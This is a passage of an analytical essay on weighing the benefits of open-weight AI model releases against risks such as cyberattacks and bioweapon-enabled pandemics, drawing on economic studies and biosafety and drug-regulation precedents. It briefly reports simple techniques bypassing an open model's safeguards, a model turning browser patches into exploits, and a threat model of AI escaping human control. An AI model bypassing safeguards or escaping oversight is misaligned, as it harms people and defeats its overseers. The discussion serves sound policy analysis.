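But the gap between release dates doesn't measure substitution time. A state agency that steals a model may need less time than the gap suggests, and a small organisation may need far more because it can't always run a model it can download. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year. That finding may be a better guide to when amateurs on either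 side get a capability.

An open release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that they find substitutes independently. If a foreign developer publishes a good substitute, both groups' waiting times end together, and the outcome then depends on how quickly each can put it to use.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. That time helps only if defenders finish preparing. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. In that case, a year's head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited head start is hardly more successful.

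After finding a flaw and writing a fix, defenders still have to get the fix to users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so if AI helps people write more fixes without also getting updates to users faster, some of the extra defensive work will help attackers.

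Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding the exploit is only one of several stages in such an attack, and that a hacker would also need to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed, and he concluded that even an open release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine". By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

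Counts of disclosed vulnerabilities can't settle the question, because they rise both when defenders find more flaws to fix and when attackers have more to exploit. The absence of a visible disaster is also weak evidence, because attackers may need time to adapt, victims may not report attacks, and defenders may have used closed models to prevent the harm.

The two companies have opposite interests. Z.ai, which publishes its weights, argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Writing for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. They also accepted that the same capabilities can help defenders. Neither company supports its claim with an estimate of how much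 harm defenders prevent and how much attackers add.

Fasano and colleagues provide evidence on one part of the calculation, how well safeguards work. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. This isn't directly comparable with Commey's assumption that safeguards stop 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, since many casual users might give up after one refusal. But the assumption affects the result. If safeguards stop less than about 42 per cent of that misuse and everything else stays at the baseline, safeguarded open weights fall below controlled access, even with all the benefits included.

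Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Three are lengths of time: how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain a substitute, how long different kinds of defenders need to obtain one, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The others are the harm from attackers who could act only because a model was public, the extra protection from wider participation, and how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work. Developers and hosting companies could record some of these, such as refusals of legitimate requests and the time from early access to a deployed fix. Without such records, Commey argues, nobody can distinguish a real head start for defenders from privileged access that never led to protection.

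## Whether benefits can be measured on the same scale as catastrophic harm

Commey's model adds attacks, privacy and competition together in arbitrary units, so it doesn't have to specify how large a saving on software would make up for one death. Anyone weighing the benefits of a release against a possible pandemic has to specify this or use a method that doesn't require it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

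Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, tried to answer this question in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out this capability in its closed model Claude Opus 4, and Greenblatt thought other companies' models had reached it or soon would. He compared a world with such open models to one where only closed models are this capable and good safeguards stop them from helping with weapons.

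He estimated that the open models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation. Most of these come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He valued each death at 1 to 10 million dollars, a range meant to include a pandemic's wider economic damage. This gives an expected cost of 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year.

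Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. To be that large, they would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with a world that had the same models without open weights. Most of what AI adds to the economy doesn't count towards this, because people would get it from hosted models anyway.

Greenblatt still thinks release would probably do more good than harm, because it could make an AI takeover less likely. In a takeover, AI systems escape human control and may kill most or all people. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30 per cent. With open weights, safety researchers outside the AI companies can retrain a model, study how it works inside and use a version that doesn't refuse requests. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do. But researchers could use the same access to make AI more capable in general,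 which he thinks is probably bad.

Even so, he does not advocate release. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and thinks campaigners could achieve more elsewhere. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against such releases. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

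### Which number decides the verdict

Greenblatt writes that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a COVID-like pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". If such a pandemic would kill 30 million people, an increase of 0.1 percentage points means 30,000 expected deaths a year, not 100,000. To reach 100,000 from such pandemics alone, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points.

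Worse pandemics could account for the remaining expected deaths. Greenblatt stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the expected total. For example, an extra 0.01 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that killed 700 million people would add the missing 70,000 expected deaths a year. He gives no breakdown, so this is only one way to make the figures agree.

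| Added yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million | Expected deaths per year | Cost at $1 million per death | Cost at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 3,000 | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 0.1 points | 30,000 | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| 0.33 points | about 100,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

Greenblatt believes his estimate is similar to those of relevant experts, but he calls it quite uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. A commenter on the post calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At today's population, that is 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4 per cent. The commenter had little idea whether this was too high or too low.

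The estimate also depends on what developers and governments do. Greenblatt guesses that leaving certain virology data out of a model's training might cut the risk to half or a third of what it would otherwise be, and that much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of it.

This hardly affects his overall verdict, because he expects far more deaths from AI in the long run. He puts expected fatalities from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20 per cent of people, or about 1.6 billion. A hundred thousand pandemic deaths is roughly one part in 16,000 of that. If a year of open release reduces the larger risk by more than that fraction, it prevents more deaths than it causes. If it increases the risk by that fraction, the expected death toll of release doubles. Using 30,000 pandemic deaths instead of 100,000 only changes the break-even point to one part in 55,000.

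So the verdict depends almost entirely on whether open weights make takeover more or less likely, and no experiment could detect a change that small. It also depends on how likely the reader thinks an AI catastrophe is. If the reader expects AI to kill 0.1 per cent of people rather than 20 per cent, open release would have to reduce that risk by more than 1 per cent each year, 200 times the proportional reduction needed at 20 per cent.

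Greenblatt named several things that would change his mind. If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would add much less. If he expected governments and companies to handle later risks competently, he probably wouldn't accept the deaths. He also thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. His verdict, written in June 2025, covers only models between the two levels of capability. AI development could pass through that range quickly.

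The benefit that Greenblatt finds decisive is a reduction in risk, so an assessment of every catastrophic risk from AI would have to include it, even if the assessor ignored all other benefits. His argument for release therefore depends more on a broad risk assessment than on a cost-benefit analysis.

### What economists have measured

The best-known estimate of the value of openness covers software in general. The Stack reported that Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) put the value of open-source software to its users at $8.8 trillion and the cost of supplying it at $4.15 billion. A blog post about their work, *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the value to users.

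That figure is the cost if every firm had to rewrite all the open-source packages it uses. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objected that firms wouldn't do this, because other companies would sell them replacements. By Whitacre's reading, an appendix to the original paper covers the case where one firm rebuilds the software and charges for it, and arrives at only $177 million, about 50,000 times smaller than the headline figure. That is also less than the cost of writing the software once, so the methods don't measure the same thing. But the difference shows how much an estimate of benefits can depend on what people would do without the free product.

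*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to many companies' models, and which handles just under 1 per cent of the market. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter and earned about 96 per cent of the revenue. Yet open models cost 87 per cent less on average, and their benchmark scores were about 90 per cent of those of closed models.

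Nagle and Yue calculated what users would save if they switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better than the closed one they were using. Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70 per cent. They applied this reduction to the world market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion, and got a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

They also calculated the reverse case, in which open models disappear and their users move to the cheapest closed model that performs at least as well. Those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more. That amount is much closer to the marginal benefit of open weights over hosted access. The $24.8 billion is what users could have saved but didn't, and publishing another model wouldn't necessarily make them switch. Some may have stayed with closed models for good reasons that prices and benchmarks don't capture.

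Even the reverse calculation excludes models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines, although these uses are among those that most depend on open weights. It also excludes what other developers learn from open models, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than everything they measured. And it treats the prices of closed models as fixed, although competition from open models probably keeps them lower.

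The figures are also getting old. According to the investor's blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open models later accounted for 69.1 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, counting only models that the investor could classify as open or closed. However, Nagle pointed out in an MIT Sloan article that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models.

Given these limits, Greenblatt's doubt about ordinary benefits looks reasonable. The top of the realised range, $1.23 billion, is about 1 per cent of his lowest figure for the harm. At $1 million per death, it would offset 1,230 deaths a year, which is the expected yearly toll from a 0.004 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million. His figure for the added chance is at least 24 times as high. Only part of the $1.23 billion belongs in the comparison, because users would still have the weaker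 open models if a developer withheld its most dangerous ones.

People pay less for AI than it is worth to them, so market figures alone can't prove the point. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT give consumers $97 billion of value beyond their price. This is almost as large as Greenblatt's low figure, but it covers chatbots as a whole, and most of that value doesn't require anyone to publish weights.

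The developer's own earnings can't replace these missing estimates because they leave out most of what other people gain. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated that the short-term benefits of openness to a model's owner cover less than half of its immediate costs, and they conclude that owners publish their models mainly for longer-term reasons.

### The gain-of-function review

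The US government has tried before to assess catastrophic risks and benefits together. In October 2014 it paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. It was concerned that a modified virus might escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. The National Institutes of Health commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) used the results to advise the government.

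*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a progress update by Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), described Gryphon's work on accidents as quantitative and its work on deliberate harm as semi-quantitative. The finished analysis had fewer usable numbers than that description suggests, as the NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) explained.

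| Subject | What Gryphon provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | How much riskier an accident is with a modified virus than with a natural one | The absolute risk |
| Theft and other deliberate acts | Mostly a qualitative review, with some modelling of how an outbreak would spread | How likely such an act is |
| Misuse of published findings | A qualitative comparison with information already available | A numerical estimate |
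| Benefits | A qualitative review, including whether safer methods could provide the same benefit | The probability and size of each benefit |

The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that Gryphon could not supply it because nobody had collected the data. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and Gryphon found only one source that measured human error in biological laboratories, so it had to use error rates mainly from the aerospace and nuclear industries. They wrote that without absolute numbers, the debate left open how much risk was acceptable to begin with.

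A relative figure can mislead, because a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large risk may matter a lot. For pandemic influenza, Gryphon used the 1918 strain as its baseline, and no type of modification it studied seemed to increase the risk greatly. The NSABB Working Group pointed out that the 1918 strain is so dangerous that almost any increase would look small. The choice of baseline affects the marginal risk of an AI model in the same way.

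The working group concluded that nobody could use Gryphon's analysis to directly compare the risks and benefits of a particular project. It would have liked an attempt to quantify the benefits, but accepted that Gryphon may have done the best it could with the available information.

Gryphon's review of benefits was still useful because it separated those that required gain-of-function research from those that scientists could get in other ways. For example, it found a clear need for experiments that help manufacturers grow seasonal flu vaccines, but few unique benefits from work on pandemic influenza. An assessor could sort the benefits of an open-weight model the same way before anyone quantifies them.

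The board used the analysis in two steps. It first selected a small group of experiments by risk alone: those likely to produce a virus that spreads easily and uncontrollably among people and causes serious illness or death. It then recommended an extra review of these experiments before funding. Under NSABB (2016), reviewers would apply eight principles, including that the potential benefits to society must justify the risks and that no equally effective but less risky method is feasible. The board voted unanimously in May 2016 to finalise the recommendations with minor edits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

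This resembles the two-stage rule for AI models, except that an experiment above the threshold goes to a closer review that considers benefits, and the reviewers may still approve it. The board could be more flexible partly because it also recommended continuing oversight of funded projects. A regulator could later stop such a project, but it could not recall an AI model's weights once they were released.

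The recommendations did not strictly follow the analysis either. Casagrande commented at the board's meeting that its draft did not entirely match Gryphon's findings on the relative risk of one type of experiment.

### How medicines regulators compare benefits and risks

Medicines regulators routinely compare benefits with risks, usually without adding them up. Under EU law, they must refuse to authorise a medicine if the balance of benefits and risks is not favourable. But a report by a working group at the European Medicines Agency quotes a 1998 complaint from an international council of medical science organisations that there was "no defined and tested algorithm or summary metric" for combining benefits and risks.

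The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a structured qualitative approach, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014). FDA staff identify the considerations that matter most and explain how these led to the decision. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biologic Products* calls the result "an informed judgment". In an earlier draft, quoted in comments by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, the FDA wrote that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment".

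European regulators have explored more numerical methods, including models that score and weight each effect of a drug. A report from the European Medicines Agency suggests that a full model would be most useful in difficult or contentious cases, such as when the weight given to each effect could determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

By that standard, the release of a very capable open-weight model would be a good candidate for a full numerical model. But drug regulators usually have clinical trials that measure benefits and side effects in the same group of patients, whereas estimates of some of the largest benefits and harms of open-weight models are guesses. Developers could more easily copy the FDA's practice of setting out the evidence and uncertainty on each side and giving reasons for the decision.

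### Rare disasters

Experience will do little to correct an estimate of a very rare harm. If the added chance of a pandemic is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that a decade will pass without one is 99 per cent, and if it is 0.33 per cent, the chance is still about 97 per cent. A decade without a pandemic would therefore give analysts almost no evidence about which figure was right, although the first means 30,000 expected deaths a year and the second 100,000.

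People who analyse catastrophic risks sometimes stop comparing options by their average outcome. The NSABB Working Group considered several other rules, including "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It warned that strict use of this rule would make policy on new technology very cautious, because almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster.

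Maximin gives limited guidance on open models. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, it favours withholding the weights. But anyone who takes AI takeover seriously will think the worst outcome is possible whether or not a developer publishes, in which case maximin favours neither option. They would still have to estimate which option makes takeover more probable.

The working group adopted a risk threshold to identify experiments of concern and a comparison of risks and benefits to judge them, though it doubted that a strict calculation was possible. This approach seems right for open models too. An estimate of a rare harm can show whether a release deserves much closer attention, even if the estimate is too uncertain to subtract from the benefits.

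### Benefits without a price

Nobody buys or sells a wider distribution of power over AI, so it has no market price. Economists can ask people what they would pay for it, but few people could give a considered answer.

An analyst can count part of this benefit as a reduction in the risk of harm. Greenblatt, for example, thinks that greater public awareness of AI would reduce the risk that a small group uses it to carry out a coup. An analyst could in principle estimate that effect in the same terms as the risk of a pandemic, though the data would be no better than for pandemics. The rest of the benefit is the value people place on having a say in how a model behaves, even when this doesn't prevent a disaster. An assessment can describe this value and state who would gain it, but a numerical estimate would add little and would seem more precise than it is.

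Some harms are just as hard to price. Greenblatt's range for the value of a death includes wider economic damage, but it would be hard to include how fear of bioterrorism might change people's lives.

### When other people bear the risk

People can't opt out of a pandemic the way patients can refuse a medicine. The NSABB Working Group thought decision-makers should consider how fairly the risks and benefits of research with pandemic potential are distributed globally. It accepted that researchers could not get consent from every member of the public, and suggested representative and publicly accountable decision-making instead. Greenblatt's idea of a citizens' assembly serves a similar purpose.

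Putting a dollar value on a death also requires a judgement about fairness. If analysts base the value on what people can afford to pay for safety, deaths in poor countries count for less. Using the same value for everyone avoids this, but analysts still have to choose it, and the highest figure in Greenblatt's range is ten times the lowest. Reporting expected deaths separately from dollars, and by region where possible, would show readers how many people might die and where, which a single dollar total does not.

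### What a refusal to estimate implies

Even if benefits and harms are hard to compare, the developer still has to publish the weights or withhold them, and either choice implies a comparison, whether or not the developer names a figure. If it publishes a model that it expects to cause 100,000 deaths a year, it is acting as if the benefits are worth at least that many lives. If it withholds a model that it expects to cause 50, it is acting as if the benefits are worth less than 50 lives, or 50 to 500 million dollars at Greenblatt's prices.

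The implied value is only a rough bound, and it may not match what the developer thinks, especially if the developer was just following a fixed risk limit.

Analysts can calculate how much the unmeasured benefits would have to be worth to offset the expected harm by subtracting the benefits they can measure from that harm. With Greenblatt's lowest figure for the harm and Nagle and Yue's highest for the realised savings, the remainder is about 99 billion dollars a year, or 12 dollars for each person in the world. With Greenblatt's highest figure, it is about 120 dollars per person.

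The harm accepted in exchange for spreading power over AI more widely can be described as twelve dollars a year or as a hundred thousand deaths a year. The first may sound modest while the second sounds terrible, so an assessment that reports only one will push readers towards an answer.

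## Why benefit estimates do not carry over between organisations

An assessor who can report lives and dollars side by side still has to decide whose benefits to count. A software company, a hospital and a government could each estimate what it would gain from the release of the same model and reach very different figures without any of them making a mistake.

Organisations may gain different things from releasing a model openly, such as revenue, a research tool or better public services. They may also bear different shares of the harm, or rank aims differently, for instance by caring more about competition than about national security. Only the last of these is a disagreement about values. Two companies whose directors agree about what is good for the world can still reach opposite decisions, because one would lose customers by releasing its model and the other would gain them.

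This may be a good reason to keep benefits out of a risk assessment, depending on which parts of an estimate fail to carry over.

### What a developer counts and what society counts

Commey ranks release policies by their value to society, but also gives a formula for what a private laboratory would try to maximise. In words, it is:

laboratory's payoff = profit − (share of harm it bears × total harm)

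Society's welfare includes all benefits and harms, but the laboratory's payoff includes public benefits only if somebody pays the laboratory for them. If a clinic uses a free open model to translate its leaflets, society gains but the laboratory may earn nothing.

The share of harm that a developer bears may depend on how it releases the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people usually expect closed models to meet product safety standards. For open models, no established norm divides responsibility for safety between the developer and the users.

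Commey argues that a private laboratory could withhold too much or publish too much, but doesn't calculate which policy it would choose. A laboratory that profits from controlling access may withhold too much, because it doesn't count the protection that outside defenders would have gained. It would have an incentive to withhold even if doing so did nothing for security. A developer that profits from wide adoption may publish too much, because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

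An example with invented figures shows both errors. Suppose that releasing a model brings the public 10 units of benefit and 4 units of harm. A hosted provider would lose 3 units of revenue by releasing的 model, while a platform company would gain 3. Each company would bear a tenth of the harm.

The revenue the provider loses stays with its customers, and the platform company's 3 units come out of other companies' earnings. Both are transfers, which cancel out when everyone's gains and losses are added up, so the total for society is the 10 units minus the harm.

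| Harm from release | Society | Hosted provider | Platform company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | −3 − 0.4 = −3.4 | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 |
| 14 | 10 − 14 = −4 | −3 − 1.4 = −4.4 | 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 |

The hosted provider withholds the model and the platform company publishes it, whether the harm is 4 units or 14. Release is good for society at 4 units and bad at 14, so each company's decision is bad for society in one of the two cases.

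Making developers bear more of the harm would help with only one of these errors. If the platform company had to bear 30 per cent of the harm, it would publish only when the harm was below 10 units, which happens, with these numbers, to be the point where release stops being good for society. If it had to bear all the harm, it would withhold any model that did more than 3 units of harm, including the one that would leave society 6 units better off. No change in liability would persuade the hosted provider to publish, because it would lose 3 units even if the model were harmless.

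Treating profit as a pure transfer is a simplification. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers may have less reason to invest in expensive research if people use open models instead of paying for closed ones. Suppose the hosted provider would have spent its lost revenue on research worth an extra 2 units to the public. Society's gain in the first case would fall from 6 to 4. An assessment should count the value of the lost research, but not the lost revenue as well.

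An economic model in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that private and social returns can differ widely. Over the period it covers, the best open-weight models closed about half of their capability gap with the leading models. This gave developers who build on AI models an estimated gain worth between 18 and 49 per cent of a year's paid revenue, depending on how their sensitivity to price is measured. The narrowing gap also made closed models lose commercial value faster, and increased the difference between their social and private returns.

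### Four kinds of business

Commey discusses four kinds of business with different interests in openness. A hosted-model provider earns revenue from controlled access. According to Fortune (2025), most leading AI companies keep their models private because publishing a model can let rivals copy it, fine-tune it or turn it into a cheap commodity. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models shift with their relative prices and capabilities, so these companies have some reason to worry.

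A platform company gains if others adopt its model as a standard. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that releasing its Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", as it would for closed providers. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Llama gave Meta influence over the AI industry, even as rivals earned more by selling access.

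Zuckerberg's statement is about what openness costs Meta. It shows why OpenAI couldn't use Meta's estimate of that cost, but it isn't evidence of a public benefit.

Meta's 2024 estimate may no longer apply to Meta itself. By August 2026 the company was offering its Muse Spark 1.2 model through its products and an API. Nolan suggests that Meta's renewed interest in openness may partly be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

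The terms of a release also affect who benefits. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though apparently not all, can use the model for free. Businesses that have to pay for it benefit less. Criminals can ignore the licence, so its restrictions will probably reduce the benefits more than the harm.

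A cloud provider can profit whether models are open or closed, because it rents out the computers that run them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer downloads of Muse Spark Open through their cloud services, and several smaller companies sell hosted access to it. These companies can earn money from a release without paying to train the model.

A downstream business, meaning one that uses or builds on other companies' models, may value portability more than the developer does. If it can move a model between suppliers, no single supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model at short notice. Commey suggests that such a business should consider operating costs, where its data must be kept, whether it needs to customise the model, and whether it has the staff to keep the system secure. These factors vary between organisations, so two hospitals could gain very different amounts from the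 same weights.

### Checking claims from both sides

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that these models strengthen safety and cybersecurity and speed up innovation, according to Fortune (2026).

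Until then, the companies' positions had matched their interests. But Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter eventually had 235 signatories, including Amazon (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

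A company's business model therefore doesn't fully predict what it will say about openness. However, signing the letter was easy because it didn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Google and OpenAI also have some open-weight models, which restrictions might have affected.

Zuckerberg argued for openness in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He said that distributing AI widely would prevent any one company, government or AI system from gaining too much power. He also asked for changes in US policy that would help Meta, including fewer restrictions on training data and protection for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The essay describes how open models might benefit the public but includes very little about how they might benefit Meta. PPC Land pointed out that the essay, at about 6,500 words, never mentions advertising, Meta's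 main source of revenue.

Companies that sell closed access need the same scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. He justified this on national security grounds, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors that train on its models' outputs.

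The two chief executives disagree about distillation, and each takes the side that suits his company. That is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that either is wrong. Amodei also opposed banning US businesses from using Chinese open models, though he acknowledged that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition.

### When people rank aims differently

Even someone with no money at stake may value a release differently from someone else in the same position. CSET, writing while the US government was preparing NTIA's 2024 report, described five priorities that affect how people judge open models:

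- research and innovation
- national security and international competition
- visibility and oversight
- safety and security
- a balanced distribution of power in the industry

The same effect can count as good under one priority and bad under another. If customers leave a large closed provider for open models, someone who wants to spread power more widely will be pleased, but someone who wants faster research may worry that the provider will have less money to fund it.

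Suppose that 6 of the 10 units of benefit in the earlier example come from research and 4 from a wider distribution of power, and that the harm is 8 units. Someone who values both benefits in full will support release, which leaves society 2 units better off, but someone who gives no weight to the distribution of power will count only 6 units of benefit and oppose it. They can disagree about release even if they agree on every fact about the model, so more evidence about it won't resolve their disagreement.

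Most real disagreements are less clear-cut. CSET argues that many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to measure, and that people often respond to this uncertainty by emphasising the benefits or risks tied to their own priorities. Someone who cares most about innovation may then assume that open models speed it up a great deal, which is a factual claim that evidence could disprove.

CSET also found that people with the same priority can disagree about openness. Some people who put safety first favour open models because more researchers can look for flaws, while others oppose them because anyone can remove the safeguards. CSET analysed arguments and did not survey anyone, so it can't show how common each view is. But its analysis does suggest that people who disagree about openness should compare their factual assumptions before concluding that their values differ.

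A claim about benefits can also lose its conditions when one organisation cites another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on decision-makers' tolerance for risk. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, cite the report for the claim that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, but leave out both conditions. Their framework is about highly capable models, which the original statement excluded.

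### Do risk estimates carry over any better?

The argument for leaving benefits out is strongest for a developer's private gains, which a properly calculated social benefit already excludes. In the invented example, the hosted provider and the platform company could both accept that release brings the public 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm, even though they would make opposite decisions about releasing a model.

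Risk estimates depend on incentives too. In the dispute over GLM-5.3, for example, a company that sells closed access tested a rival's open model.

An assessor's choice of which risks to include can matter as much as the measurements. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Greenblatt, by contrast, thought the effect on AI takeover decided the whole question. Readers who disagree about whether to include this risk will disagree about the total, even if they accept every other number.

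Some effects are harms only from a particular country's point of view. CSET counts it as a risk to US national security that open models could help US adversaries keep pace in AI research. A Chinese official could count the same effect as a benefit.

Still, risk estimates probably carry over better than benefit estimates on average. Nearly everyone counts a pandemic or an attack on a hospital as a harm, but people disagree about whether American leadership in open models is a benefit. Outside evaluators can also rerun many tests of dangerous capabilities on a published model, while a claim that release will bring in new customers or speed up a company's research may depend on records only the company has.

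Some benefit estimates are easier to check than some risk estimates. Anyone can compare the price of running an open model with that of a hosted one, while an estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack is mostly guesswork. The difference between benefit and risk estimates is therefore one of degree, and it justifies checking benefit estimates more carefully. Excluding every estimate that depends on incentives would also exclude many risk estimates.

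### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to report public and private benefits separately. Commey recommends distinguishing benefits to security, benefits of wider access, the laboratory's own profits, and harms to other people. In the second case of the invented example, the platform company would report 10 units of public benefit, 3 of private gain and 14 of harm, of which it would bear 1.4. Readers could then see that the release was good for the company and bad for everyone else. But the company could still make the release appear good for society by exaggerating the public benefit, for example by raising its estimate from 10 to 15.

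Publishing the assumptions behind each figure makes exaggeration easier to catch. Commey proposes a release memorandum that lists the period covered, the groups affected, and estimates of each group's chance of getting the capability with and without release, along with the evidence for them. It would also list in advance the developments that should reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model or evidence that users are removing safeguards.

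Commey's own paper is a good example of such disclosure. It says that its most consequential structural assumption is its ranking of the policies by benefit, and acknowledges that none of its tests change that ranking. A reader who would rank the policies differently knows which assumption to change. Disclosure is less useful when an estimate depends on confidential sales or usage data, because outsiders can't check the data even if the method is public.

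An assessment could also report the effects and let each decision-maker apply its own values. This works well for a hospital deciding whether to use a model, because it can judge how much privacy matters to it and whether it can afford the hardware. It works less well for the decision to publish, which one organisation makes on behalf of everyone the model might affect. A developer that applies its own values can easily mix in its own interests. It may reasonably care more about privacy than about competition, but it shouldn't count other people's injuries at a tenth of their size just because it expects to pay for only a tenth of them.

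A third party with no financial stake could make the judgement instead. Meta has taken a step in this direction by giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to decide alone. But the directors still serve a company that its founder controls, and checking a model against safety criteria doesn't involve checking claims about its benefits to the public.

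Amodei's proposal for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, has the same gap. He argues that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Tests before release could provide evidence about the harm a model might do, but they wouldn't measure how much start-ups or researchers would gain from having its weights.

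CSET suggested that NTIA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology study some of the missing benefits, including which kinds of research open models have enabled that closed ones have not. A public agency doesn't lose customers when somebody publishes a model, so it could estimate these benefits more credibly than a developer. But governments have their own aims, and the current US administration wants American open models to lead the world. An agency could first publish its estimates of the effects, then show how the result changes when the aims are ranked differently. Elected officials would still have to choose a ranking, and would have to do so openly.

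## How to read a risk-only finding in the debate about openness

Until a public agency publishes such estimates, people debating open models will mostly have findings about risk to cite. A risk finding can be correct and still not support the conclusion someone draws from it.

Some readers have taken the word "marginal" to mean small. When Kapoor and colleagues discussed their framework online, one reader objected that victims would not agree that the risks were low, and mentioned a company that lost $25 million to a deepfake of its chief financial officer. Kapoor and colleagues replied that they meant the risk that open models add, not that this risk was small, and agreed that people should assess it proactively.

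### Three conclusions that don't follow

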